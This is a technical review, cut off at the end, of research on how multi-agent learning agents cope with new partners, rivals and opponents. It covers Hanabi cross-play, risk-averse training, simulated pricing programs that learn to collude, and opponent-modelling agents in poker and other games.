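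Agents from separate training runs can now play Hanabi together almost perfectly, so researchers have turned to harder partners. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests agents by pairing them with programs that learned to imitate people from more than 100,000 human games. Researchers can access these programs only through an online service, and they get a public set of 3,079 games to learn from.

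*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports single-attempt Hanabi scores for coding agents, in three sets. The scores averaged 6.62, 14.91 and 16.08 in self-play, and 5.51, 13.72 and 15.97 in cross-play. The loss from self-play to cross-play shrank from 17% to under 1% as play improved, although scores in the weakest set varied too much for its loss to mean much. Even the best set is far behind specialised Hanabi agents.

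Different seeds may be too small a difference between partners, since two laboratories following the same published method would also write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, varying details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of layers. They discarded the 11 versions whose agents played badly with their own partners. Agents from the remaining versions averaged 4.89 with partners they had not trained with from the same version, and 4.85 with partners from other versions. Testing across seeds was therefore a fair substitute for testing across separate code in this case. But Other-Play is designed to suppress arbitrary choices, and ordinary self-play might be more sensitive to such details.

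### Changing the teammate and the opponent separately

Most of these experiments swap only partners. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, swapped both partners and opponents in the same game. They also propose a different reason why partners fail together, that one may have learned to leave the work to the other.

One of their examples shows how this happens. Two players each receive 1 point if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. When one works and the other idles, neither can gain by changing, and together they earn 1.6. Which of them works is an arbitrary convention. Suppose the first player works in half of the training runs and the second in the other half. After a swap, half of the pairs still have one worker and one idler. A quarter have two workers and earn 1.2, and a quarter have two idlers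 and earn nothing. The average is 1.1, a loss of 31%. If everybody worked, every pair would earn 1.2, which is less than the 1.6 of a well-matched pair but more than the average of 1.1 after a swap.

*Strategic risk aversion* pushes agents towards working by making them pessimistic about their partners. In training, each agent plays with a stand-in that tries to lower its reward but pays a penalty for behaving differently from the real partner. The agent's policy π is scored by

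the minimum over stand-ins s of U(π, s) + (1/τ) × D(s, partner),

where D measures how far the stand-in's behaviour departs from the partner's. When τ is close to zero, any departure is too costly and training is ordinary. As τ grows, the stand-in approaches a saboteur. The idea resembles the restricted Nash response in poker. In the example above, an agent that expects its partner to stop working more than 40% of the time does better to work itself.

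Qu and colleagues swapped separately trained partners in a simplified Overcooked kitchen, where moving slightly reduces an agent's reward. In all 30 runs of independent PPO, one agent learned to stand still and benefit from the other's work. In risk-averse pairs, both agents worked, and they did better than the PPO agents whether paired with their own partners or with ones they hadn't trained with.

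In Tag, two chasers share a reward for catching a runner. The researchers trained runners first and froze them, then trained 30 pairs of chasers with each method against one fixed runner. They swapped chasers between pairs, then repeated all the pairings with a runner that no chaser had met. The ordinary chasers did well with their own partners against the familiar runner, but their performance fell sharply when the partner or the runner changed. The risk-averse chasers caught the familiar runner slightly less often, but their performance fell much less after either change.

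The result for the new runner is more surprising because the risk-averse chasers, like the others, had trained against a single runner. The stand-in had replaced only their fellow chaser, yet practice with this difficult partner also prepared them for a different opponent. A convention between the chasers cannot easily explain this, but untrained situations can, because an uncooperative partner would leave a chaser in positions that it would otherwise rarely see. A trade-off would also produce the small drop in performance against the familiar runner, so the experiment does not separate these two explanations.

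Qu and colleagues report that a larger entropy bonus did not solve the problem in their kitchen or in Tag. This seems to contradict Forkel and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Forkel and colleagues studied games in which all players receive the same reward, so no player gains by idling. In the simplified kitchen, each agent loses reward for its own movements, and an agent that treats all options alike may still prefer to let its partner do the moving. In Hanabi, the risk-averse agents also lost less than ordinary agents when paired with strangers. However, the ordinary agents were a weak standard of comparison, because Qu and colleagues used an entropy bonus of 0.001, a tenth of the setting that had already produced very brittle agents for Forkel and colleagues.

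The method also helped language models that debate school mathematics problems. Two models answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own twice. In all six pairings of models of different sizes, risk-averse training raised the share of problems that both models answered correctly after revision by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. The researchers trained each model only once per method, so chance differences in training may account for some of the smaller gains.

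### A team that coped with a new teammate

LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, found no such brittleness. In their simulation, two drones chase moving targets and two observers help find them. One set of agents learned by independent PPO, always with the same teammates. For a second set, LeRoy and Kolb kept three policies for each of the four positions, each with a different learning algorithm, and drew one per position at random in every episode, so teammates kept changing. The second set trained for three times as many steps in total, so that each policy got as much practice as those in the first.

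The researchers then replaced one team member in each episode with a policy trained by a fourth algorithm, which neither set had met.

| Training | Reward with familiar teammates | Reward with a new teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed team, independent PPO | 125 | 129 |
| Rotating team | 153 | 175 |
| Fixed team, one shared network per role | −4 | 6 |

The performance of the agents from the fixed team did not drop when a teammate changed. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that independent PPO had learned the game itself rather than the habits of a particular team, and that rotation brought no significant benefit.

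The first conclusion has better support than the second. LeRoy and Kolb judge the difference of 45 points insignificant because the ranges given by the standard deviations, 154 for the fixed team and 180 for the rotating team, overlap. But these standard deviations measure how much rewards vary between single episodes, and an average over many episodes is far more precise. With about 110 independent episodes per method, a difference of 45 would pass the usual test of significance. Luck in training could still explain the difference, and only repeated training runs would show whether it does. The rotating team was also ahead with familiar teammates, so rotation may have made its agents better players in general. The results for the agents with a shared network are not evidence about brittleness, because those agents had hardly learned the task.

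The task also probably gave the agents little opportunity to form conventions, and so may be closer to gathering apples than to Hanabi. When an observer spots a target, nearby drones see it automatically, so there is no signal that two teams could learn to interpret differently. Teams could still differ in who covers which area or who chases which target, but the targets bounce around unpredictably, which would upset any fixed arrangement.

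Even games built to study coordination can lack competing conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a toy version of Hanabi that originally had only one best joint policy, so well-trained pairs would all agree. The game posed a coordination problem only after its rewards were made symmetrical.

LeRoy and Kolb offer a different explanation. In independent learning, teammates keep changing as they learn, which may prevent an agent from becoming fitted to any one version of them. The Hanabi results suggest that this doesn't always happen. The agents that Forkel and colleagues trained with a small entropy bonus also learned by independent PPO with changing teammates, and they lost between 37% and 99% of their score with strangers. Laser tag agents also learned side by side, and they lost up to 72%.

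LeRoy and Kolb also did not check whether the replacement teammate, which came from a different algorithm, behaved differently from the agent it replaced. The other three team members stayed the same. They could test their claim more directly by training many fixed teams from different seeds and exchanging members between them. If those teams had learned to divide the work differently, the swaps would show whether the difference mattered.

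## Simulated pricing algorithms matched with new competitors

Two firms that sell similar products are partly rivals and partly partners. Each can take customers from the other by charging less, but both earn more if both keep prices high. Economists have simulated such markets to find out whether pricing programs learn to collude, that is, to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Several researchers then matched the trained programs with new competitors, much as others swapped partners in Hanabi. One group also changed whether a program could see its rival's prices, which tests the program's dependence on that rival more directly than the swaps in other games do.

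### How the programs learn to charge more

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) introduced the market that most later work uses. In each period, two programs simultaneously choose one of 15 prices. A fixed formula determines how many customers buy each product and how many buy neither. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price, which is the equilibrium price for a single period, is about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

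Each program uses Q-learning, which stores what it has learned in a table. The table has a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged in the last period and a column for every price the program could charge now, which makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the total profit that would follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting for less. After each period, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

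new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the next situation).

In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. A program normally charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks a price at random to gain experience. The probability of a random choice starts at 100% and falls to 37% after 250,000 periods and less than 2% after a million.

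The *collusion index* measures how much of the possible extra profit the firms obtain:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The profit index is 0 when each firm earns the competitive profit of about 0.22 per period, and 1 when each earns the monopoly profit of about 0.34. It averaged 0.85 over 1,000 pairs. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price in the next, and both then returned to their old prices over several periods. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable.

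### Swapping competitors after training

Calvano and colleagues then matched programs from different training runs. They turned off the programs' random choices but let them keep updating their tables. The index fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered. The 20% may overstate the remaining collusion, because two firms that both charged the listed price just above the competitive one would score about 12%.

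These programs were still learning during the test, so it does not show exactly what each one had learned in training. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, froze the policies before swapping them. They used a list of 20 prices and trained pairs at eight cost levels, with an average index between 0.70 and 0.87. When they matched programs whose training had differed only in the random seed, profits fell to the competitive level on average. Letting the frozen programs play until their prices settled did not raise profits.

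They also matched programs from markets with different costs. Each program kept the cost it had trained with, but its rival's cost was new. The index was 72% lower than in training, calculated with the same formula as cross-play loss. The new costs were probably not the main cause of the drop, because each program also faced a rival it had not trained against, and collusion broke down most completely when the two firms' costs were equal or nearly equal. The index was higher at larger cost differences mostly because of the lower-cost firm, which earned far more than its competitor.

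*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports the largest test, with 1,024 pairs trained in the 15-price market. Across 2,000 random matchings of frozen programs, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, a loss of 80%. This paper's index uses prices instead of profits, which gives lower values. If both firms charged the price that corresponds to 0.669, they would earn about 87% of the possible extra profit, so before rematching these pairs colluded about as strongly as the original ones.

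That conversion does not work for programs matched with new competitors, because the two often charge very different prices, and profits can then be worse than the average price suggests. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) found that most random pairings of frozen programs earned less than two firms charging the competitive price would. The programs often lost more than their gains from collusion, even though their new competitors had not been trained to exploit them.

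Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched programs from different pairs that had settled on the same price, and the index fell just as far, to 0.138. A simple convention about which price to charge therefore cannot explain the collapse. If two such programs started at their shared price, they would both stay there, because each has learned to repeat it. But the researchers averaged over all 225 possible starting positions, and from most of them the programs evidently failed to reach the shared price. Each pair had learned its own way of getting back to high prices, which did not work when its programs were matched with programs from other pairs.

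### Hiding the rival's price

Eschenbaum and colleagues then trained new programs whose only input was their own last price. When they froze these programs and paired them with programs they had not trained with, the index was almost the same as in training at every cost level. Restarting the original pairs from random prices also made little difference.

This is the most direct test of whether dependence on the training rival causes brittleness. Each program still trained with a single rival in the same kind of market and used the same learning rule, but it could no longer base its price on what the rival had done. The loss from meeting a new competitor disappeared, even though the programs' training exposure was just as narrow.

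Part of this result follows from the design, because a frozen program whose only input is its own last price goes through the same sequence of prices whichever competitor it faces. It was less certain that such programs would learn to charge high prices, and they did so only at the higher cost levels. At the lower cost levels, the index was already low in training, so a new competitor could not reduce it much.

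Hiding the rival's price also shrank the table. With 20 prices, a program that sees both firms' last prices has 400 situations to learn about, while one that sees only its own has 20. Each entry therefore received about 20 times as much experience for the same amount of training. This extra experience could have prevented failures in poorly trained situations, separately from any benefit of removing dependence on the rival's price. A test that kept the table small but still showed the program a rough version of its rival's price would help separate the two effects.

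These programs are also not safe from a rival that adapts to them, because they cannot see a price cut and so cannot retaliate against it. Under the market's demand formula, a firm that always charged the monopoly price would earn about 0.20 per period if its rival undercut it at the most profitable price for the rival. That is less than the 0.22 the firm would earn under competition, while the rival would earn about 0.41. Ignoring the other firm therefore protects a program when its rival is replaced by a similar program, but can leave it badly exposed to a rival that adapts to exploit it.

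### What the programs learn about other prices

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the collapse to the way exploration narrows during training. At first, random choices take the programs through the whole table. As these choices become rarer, the programs spend almost all their time at the few prices they have settled on and stop updating the other entries. When a program meets a new competitor, it is led to those other entries, which still hold their starting values or reflect only a handful of tries.

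Calling these entries "untrained" is too strong for the original experiment. Calvano and colleagues calculate that random choices alone update each entry about 20 times, after which its starting value makes up only about 3% of the estimate. But their exploration schedule implies that half of these updates happen in about the first 58,000 periods, when the rival is still choosing at random about four times in five. Many entries may therefore reflect how well a price worked against a mostly random rival, which is a poor guide to how well it would work against a trained one.

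To test their explanation, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made the price list finer without adding training, so the same experience had to cover more entries. The index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. This supports the idea that having less experience per entry weakens coordination. But because all these pairs had trained together, it does not show that more experience would help programs handle new competitors. To test that, researchers would need to vary the amount of exploration and then swap the partners. The effect of a finer list also depends on the training method. Calvano and colleagues let most pairs train until their policies stopped changing, and still measured a profit-based index of 70% with 100 prices.

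Training also brought some order to the rest of the table. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, the two programs ended up at the same prices, or the same repeating cycle of prices, from all 225 starting positions. After a forced price change, trained pairs returned to their earlier prices 99% of the time, compared with 70% for pairs of tables filled with random numbers. The entries for unusual prices therefore worked well together, but only in the pair that had learned them. Two factors seem to contribute to this. Exploration leaves little experience of unusual prices, and many routes back to a high price would work equally well, so each pair keeps whichever route it happens to learn.

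### Fitting a partner without a model of it

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found little sign that programs that work so well with their partners have learned anything about how those partners behave. When they forced one program to raise its price, which can only help its rival in that period, the rival still cut its own price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, much as it did after the other program cut its price, so the apparent punishment did not depend on whether the other firm had done harm.

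The researchers also tested each program against a scripted rival that kept its price high until the program undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Both started at a high price, so a program could have sustained cooperation by leaving its price unchanged. Instead, 77% of the programs undercut the rival within four periods and never returned to cooperation. The researchers also wrote rules by hand that punished undercutting and fitted them into a table of the same size, so the programs' tables were large enough to hold a better policy.

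Across nine scripted rivals, the programs' index averaged 0.155. A low index can be the result of the best reply. Against a rival that always charges the competitive price, the best reply is to do the same, which gives an index of 0, and the programs averaged 0.12. Against a rival that always charges the monopoly price, the best reply under the demand formula gives an index of about 0.42, but the programs averaged only 0.22 because they cut their prices much further than they needed to, and so gave up profit.

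Most programs were also not best responses to the partners they had trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each frozen partner and found that it would have earned 17.5% more on average. Only 124 of 2,048 programs were playing a best response. In five pairs trained until their policies were stable, the gap was still 10.4%. Calvano and colleagues had reported an average shortfall of 0.2% at the prices the programs normally charged. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered one price change at a time, while theirs allowed a sequence of changes.

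These programs had faced only one rival, and their prices depended heavily on what it did, but optimisation had not made them the best possible policies against it. A policy can therefore be highly brittle, with large losses against new competitors, even when its fit to the original rival is imperfect and it could have earned much more against that rival.

### One partner or several during training

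Most pricing experiments train every program with a single rival. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, instead varied exposure at random. In some runs, four agents formed two permanent pairs. In others, the researchers shuffled the pairs again and again throughout training. A Q-learning table chose the agents' prices. (Each agent also contained a small language model, but its influence was too weak to override the table's preferred price.)

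Keeping one partner raised the profit-based index by 0.27 on average over training, and the effect was positive in all 20 comparisons. In another experiment, with ordinary Q-learning programs, one permanent partner raised the index by 0.23 compared with constant reshuffling, while about three permanent partners raised it by only 0.05. The 0.05 estimate is uncertain, but having a single partner seems to matter more than how long each partnership lasts.

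The increase also appeared when agents could not see their rival's prices. By the end of training it was 0.52 in those runs, but no longer clearly different from zero in runs with visible prices. An agent that cannot see its rival's prices cannot punish it for them, so something else must have raised prices. Arslan and colleagues suggest that two agents that always meet learn from the same events. When one tries a high price, the other's profit immediately rises, whatever price the other is charging, so both agents' estimates can drift upwards together. About half of the predictions they derived from this explanation held up.

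This complicates the hidden-price result. Hiding the rival's price removes an agent's dependence on what its rival does, but meeting the same rival every time can still shape the prices it learns. The reshuffling experiment does not show whether training with a single rival also makes agents more brittle. Arslan and colleagues paired trained agents with an unfamiliar one and found a difference, but they note that the test cannot separate the effect of having adapted to one rival from the general disadvantage of meeting any new agent.

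### When learning continues in the market

Frozen policies matter if firms train their programs in a simulation and then use them unchanged. If a firm instead lets its program keep learning, the initial losses may not last. In the rematching test by Calvano and colleagues, the programs settled into new policies in less than a tenth of their original training time, although the final index was somewhat lower. Turning random choices back on restored the original level. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw collusion return to a fairly high level when programs kept updating their tables.

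The rematched programs needed about 40,000 periods to recover, which is still more than a year if firms change their prices every 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues therefore tested what pretrained programs could achieve in 10,000 periods, or about three months at that pace. They combined different kinds of pretrained policy with fast, medium or slow learning, which gave each firm ten strategies, including one that started from random estimates. They then looked for equilibria among these strategies.

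When both firms had a cost of 1, the index reached about 70% in one equilibrium and 50% in another. Programs that had trained together exceeded 80% with little or no further learning. The equilibrium figures are for well-chosen strategies, and no strategy averaged above 41% across all ten kinds of opponent. The researchers had also rescaled the tables so that the starting estimates were based on successful collusion, which made the programs more likely to keep attempting it. Lower starting estimates reduced collusion, and so did shortening the match to 3,000 periods. Collusion did not last when one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, because the lower-cost firm gained more from undercutting.

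The best learning speed depended on the original policy. Luo and colleagues compared two groups of policies that had both scored in the top third with their training partners. Against a best response, the exploitable group scored in the bottom third and the robust group in the top third. The exploitable policies generally did better when they learned quickly, while the robust ones usually did better when they learned slowly. A high score with the training partner therefore did not show how much an adapted opponent could exploit a policy, or how fast the policy should adapt.

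A familiar rival can also change how it sets prices. In *Beyond Human Intervention*, Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) trained pairs of Q-learning programs and then fixed one program's price just above the competitive level. The other lowered its price, but not far enough, and lost most of its customers. The researchers also built a neural-network learner that gave more weight to recent experience whenever its profits fell. When its rival made the same kind of price cut, this learner lowered its own price at once and kept adapting. The two learners also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the added weight on recent experience.

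Almost all these results come from one simulated market and demand formula, and most come from programs that store what they learn in tables with a few thousand entries. Such a table stores each pair of prices separately, so experience at a price of 1.70 does not change its estimates for 1.74. A neural network can generalize from one price to similar ones, which might make new competitors less disruptive or might spread an error to more prices. As in most cross-play tests, the programs also shared a learning method.

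Luo and colleagues ran a small test with language models instead of table-based algorithms, in which the models chose among four prices for 50 periods. A model with no earlier history mostly charged the competitive price unless the game began at a high one. Another model was given a record of games against Tit-for-Tat and told to predict its competitor and respond to it. It colluded almost fully with a copy of itself, and with some other models it gradually restored high prices after a long spell of competition. In this case, experience with one partner helped the model cooperate with others.

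## Tests of agents that model their opponent

Hiding a rival's price protected pricing programs from new competitors because the programs could no longer react to them. An agent with an opponent model, by contrast, observes the other agent closely, estimates which opponent it faces and picks a response accordingly. A policy fitted to one opponent uses the same response against every opponent. The modelling agent depends heavily on the other agent's behaviour, but it has usually trained with several opponents and might detect when one of them changes.

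Modelling the opponent helps only if the agent notices new behaviour in time and has a good response to it. Most tests use unfamiliar opponents with fixed policies. Fewer use opponents that switch policy mid-game, and very few use opponents that deliberately mislead the agent.

### From observations to a response

One approach is to prepare a library of possible opponents, with a response to each. The agent starts with a probability for each opponent in the library. After each observed action, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by how likely that opponent was to act that way and then rescaling the results to sum to one.

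The agent can then respond to the likeliest member or weigh all of them. Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, chose to weigh them. Their agent first learns Q(a, k), the total reward it can expect after action a against opponent k. During play it takes the action with the highest value of

the sum over all k of b(k) × Q(a, k),

where b(k) is its current belief that it faces opponent k. For a single decision this rule is exact. In longer games it is an approximation, because it treats the agent's present uncertainty as permanent and so gives no credit to actions that would help identify the opponent.

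Smith and colleagues tested a rule for combining specialists' estimates in a game where two players compete for apples. A specialist trained against one of three opponents scored 227.93 against it, while a generalist trained against all three scored 207.98, although the margins of error overlap. When the opponent could be any of the three, weighting the specialists' estimates by fixed probabilities of facing each opponent worked better than the generalist. A version that identified the opponent from the current observation also beat the generalist on average, but its results varied much more. Smith and colleagues attribute the variation to misidentified opponents. After such an error, the agent plays a response fitted to a different opponent, so it can fail in the same way as a specialist facing an opponent it wasn't trained against.

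A library has no entry for a new opponent. Jiang, Yu and Lu (2021), in *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling*, replaced it with something closer to a map:

1. The agent plays each training opponent with its own policy fixed, and the researchers record how often each pair of actions occurs.
2. From these frequencies they calculate how different any two opponents are.
3. They train a network to turn the agent's observations into a short list of numbers, so that similar opponents get similar lists.
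4. The policy receives this list along with the current observation, and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The agent should then place a new opponent between two familiar ones if it behaves like a mix of them. In one test, an attacker tried to reach a target guarded by a defender, which went after the attacker only when it came within a set distance of the target. The attacker trained against defenders that used distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.75 and 1, then met one that used 0.5. In another test, the agent had to keep a ball near a point while opponents pulled the ball away, some of them harder than any in training. In a third, a goalkeeper trained against three shooters and then faced seven new ones.

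In all three games, agents with the map earned more against new opponents than agents without it. They also did better than agents whose networks learned to predict the opponent's next action. In the ball game, the action-predicting agent at first did almost as well as the map agent against new opponents, but its reward fell as training continued. An opponent model can therefore also overfit to its training opponents. The opponents in these tests kept the same policy throughout each episode.

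### What a switch costs

Suppose an opponent at rock-paper-scissors first plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Later it switches to favouring scissors in the same proportions. The agent's library contains both strategies, and the agent starts by considering them equally likely, but it assumes that the opponent will never switch.

Each rock the opponent plays doubles the odds in favour of the rock habit, each scissors halves them, and paper leaves them unchanged. A typical first 20 rounds contain ten rocks, five papers and five scissors, so the odds reach 32 to 1, a belief of 97%. If b is the agent's belief in the rock habit, playing paper has an expected score of (2b − 1)/4 a round and playing rock has an expected score of (1 − b)/4. The agent therefore plays paper until the odds fall below 2 to 1.

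Then the opponent switches to scissors. The agent must see five more scissors than rocks before it changes its move, which takes 20 rounds on average. Until then, it loses an average of 1/4 point a round by playing paper, while rock would have won 1/4 point. It loses about 5 points in total, as much as it could have expected to win in the first 20 rounds, and ends up about 10 points behind an agent that noticed the switch at once. If the first habit had lasted 200 rounds, the delay would also have been about 200 rounds, because the agent would have had ten times as much evidence to outweigh.

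Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, avoid this build-up by tracking recent prediction errors. Each error is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the assumed policy gave to the other agent's action. The agent adds this error to a running total and subtracts an allowance for ordinary randomness, but the total cannot fall below zero. When the total reaches a threshold, the agent concludes that the other agent has switched policies and adopts the policy in its library with the lowest running total.

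Suppose a partner with four possible moves goes left with probability 0.85 and makes each other move with probability 0.05. The average error is 0.27 while the partner follows this policy, and would be 0.75 if it moved at random. The allowance is a weighted average of these two figures, about 0.32 with a weight of 0.9 on the first. If the partner starts going right, each step adds 0.95 − 0.32 = 0.63 to the total. Starting from zero, the total passes a threshold of 3 on the fifth step. The delay is the same whether the partner had been going left for 10 steps or 1,000. A lower threshold would shorten it but cause more false alarms.

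Mridul and colleagues tested the method with two predators that had to catch two prey on a 10-by-10 grid. One predator changed which prey it chased every 100 steps. The other predator averaged a reward of 89.97 per episode with the detector, compared with 60.14 for a single PPO policy trained with the same kind of switching partner. However, the PPO policy saw only the current grid and had no memory of its partner's recent moves, so a policy with memory might have matched the detector. The library also contained the switching predator's two exact policies, so the experiment tested mid-game changes only between familiar behaviours.

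*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a learner that never sees its opponent's actions, and gives a theoretical limit on its shortfall when the opponent switches policies. The paper measures this shortfall against a benchmark that, for an opponent that never changes, is the best fixed policy. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the total shortfall over K games with L switches is at most proportional to √(LK), so quadrupling the number of switches at most doubles the limit. When switches are very frequent, a second limit applies instead, based on how much the opponent's policies vary.

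### Agents that encode their partners' goals

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, tested whether agents form opponent models without being designed to. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. After training, the researchers used a linear formula to predict, from the activity inside one agent's network, which landmark each partner would end up at. The predictions were right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They were also more accurate than predictions from the agent's raw observations, so the network had made information about the partners' goals more explicit.

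The researchers then gave a trained agent two new partners, which each went straight to a different fixed landmark, leaving the third free. In the training run they describe in detail, the original group had covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. With the new partners, the success rate was 65% to 78% when the free landmark was the one the trained agent had covered most often, and 2% to 5% when it was one the agent had almost never covered.

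Each group had divided up the landmarks by habit. In the original group, one agent went to the same landmark in 99% of successful episodes. An agent that follows this arbitrary convention has little need to react to its partners. The researchers removed the convention by shuffling the order in which partners appeared in each agent's observations, so no agent could assume that a particular partner would take a particular landmark. Agents trained this way did about equally well with old and new partners. Training with several versions of each partner did not close the gap in performance between old and new partners.

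The 50% to 70% figure comes from the agents trained with shuffling, which coped with new partners, so it doesn't show that agents knew their partners' goals and failed anyway. The researchers saw a similar pattern in the ordinary agents, but those agents behaved so consistently that making the same guess every time would often have been right. A correct guess also shows only that the network contains the information, not that the policy uses it.

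### Hiding the opponent's history in poker

*AlphaExploitem* tests more directly whether an agent uses what it has observed. Its agent learned Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em with PPO by playing against past versions of itself and scripted players with obvious weaknesses, such as raising almost every time. The agent uses a transformer network to process the record of earlier hands against the current opponent. The researchers tested the agent against the scripted players from training and against new ones, then repeated the tests with the record hidden.

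The table gives average winnings per hand. The last column averages the paper's figures for the most any policy could win from each opponent.

| Game and opponents | With record | Record hidden | Equilibrium play | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, unseen | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, seen in training | 1.10 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.53 |
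| Leduc, unseen | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1.92 |

As a share of the best possible result, the agent's winnings fell from 72% against familiar opponents to 60% against unseen ones in Leduc, and from 94% to 49% in Kuhn poker. Equilibrium play earned almost the same share from both groups, so the agent's share probably fell because the opponents were unfamiliar. The researchers conclude that the agent exploits both groups equally well, since it won slightly more from the unseen opponents in Leduc, but those opponents were weaker. The agent still won more than twice as much as equilibrium play from the unseen opponents in both games.

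Hiding the record from the poker agent removed most or all of this advantage, whereas hiding the rival's behaviour in the pricing experiments removed a loss. The results probably differ because a pricing program had learned to react to one rival, and its reactions worked badly with others, while the poker agent had practised reacting to many kinds of opponent. Close attention to the other agent seems to reduce brittleness only when the agent has encountered several kinds of behaviour in training.

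The unseen players were also fairly similar to the familiar ones. For example, one familiar scripted player in Leduc raised 95% of the time, and an unseen version raised 75%. One unseen opponent in Kuhn poker alternated every 50 hands between an aggressive style and never betting. The paper does not report how long the agent took to adjust after each change, and it lists changing opponents among the things it did not evaluate.

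*StratFormer* describes a similar agent for Leduc, trained in two phases. In the first, the agent played an equilibrium policy while learning to predict its opponent's actions. In the second, it learned to imitate the best response to each of 50 training opponents, with some weight on equilibrium play if the opponent was hard to exploit. The researchers made these opponents by tilting an equilibrium policy towards a habit such as raising, calling or folding too often. They made 12 test opponents the same way, with different random variations.

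The agent won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play with the same cards. Nearly two-thirds of the total gain came from hands against the most reckless raiser, and without that opponent the average would have been 0.041. Against a player that called slightly too often, the agent did 0.171 big blinds per hand worse than equilibrium play. The researchers suspect that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folded. If so, the test cannot distinguish whether it misjudged the opponent or learned the wrong response to it.

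Predicting the opponent seemed to help. When the researchers put less weight on prediction in the second phase, the average gain fell to 0.061, and the result against an equilibrium player worsened from −0.050 to −0.283. These comparisons used fewer hands and a single trial.

*StratFormer* treats its agent's small loss to an equilibrium player as evidence of safety, and *AlphaExploitem* uses a similar test. An equilibrium player does not change its play to punish an opponent's mistakes, so these results do not show how much an adapted opponent could win from either agent.

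### Opponents outside the library

A Bayesian agent can fail completely against an opponent that its library does not cover. If the library contains a rock habit and a scissors habit, and the opponent always plays paper, the odds stay even however long the match lasts, because both habits play paper a quarter of the time. The agent therefore calculates that rock is its best move, and it loses every round.

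The agent can fail even when the opponent only combines habits from the library. Suppose that before each round the opponent picks the rock habit with probability 0.6 and the scissors habit with probability 0.4. Overall it plays rock 40% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 35%. Because it plays rock more often than scissors, the agent becomes increasingly certain that it has the rock habit and plays paper, which wins an average of 0.05 per round, when rock would win 0.10. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) proves that this kind of Bayesian agent almost always settles on a single member of its library, even if the opponent is a mixture.

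Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026), in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, fixed this by estimating the mixture itself. They measured how much an agent loses by responding to its model instead of the real opponent. On their scale, 0 is a perfect response and 1 is the loss from assuming the opponent chooses every action equally often. In Leduc and two versions of a negotiation game, the standard Bayesian method scored between 0.07 and 0.15 against mixtures of library strategies. The new method scored below 0.01 after as many games as the opponent has distinct decision situations (468 hands in Leduc).

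Neither method helped against opponents that no mixture of library strategies could match. Both scored about 1 or worse at every amount of data, up to 46,800 hands in Leduc. A method without a library learned these opponents, but slowly, reaching 0.058 in Leduc after 46,800 hands. When agents had to learn during play, this method averaged 0.49 against these opponents, while the library methods and an older method without a library averaged between 1.6 and 3.9.

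The library methods were therefore worse than having no information about the opponent. This comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because Nguyen and colleagues drew these opponents' action probabilities at random, which made equal probabilities a fairly good guess. Real opponents may be closer to those in a well-chosen library. None of the tested opponents changed during a match.

### Falling back on caution

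An agent could protect itself by relying on its model of the opponent only where it has evidence, as Johanson and Bowling's data-biased responses did in poker. *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to learned policies. The agent has a record of the target agent's past play and a simulator of the game, but cannot practise against the target.

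A maze game shows the danger of training against a copy of an opponent's recorded behaviour. The agent can run for a prize of 1, 16 or 256, with larger prizes farther away, and the opponent can run for 4 or 64. The first to reach a prize wins its value from the other. In the recorded games, the opponent always saw its rival run for 256 and responded by running for 64. An agent trained against a copy of this behaviour ran for 16, which would have won if the opponent had still run for 64. But the real opponent reacted by taking the nearby 4, so the agent lost 4 instead of winning 16.

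The cautious agent instead prepares for the worst opponent that fits the record. It chooses the policy π that achieves

the maximum over π of the minimum over μ of U(π, μ),

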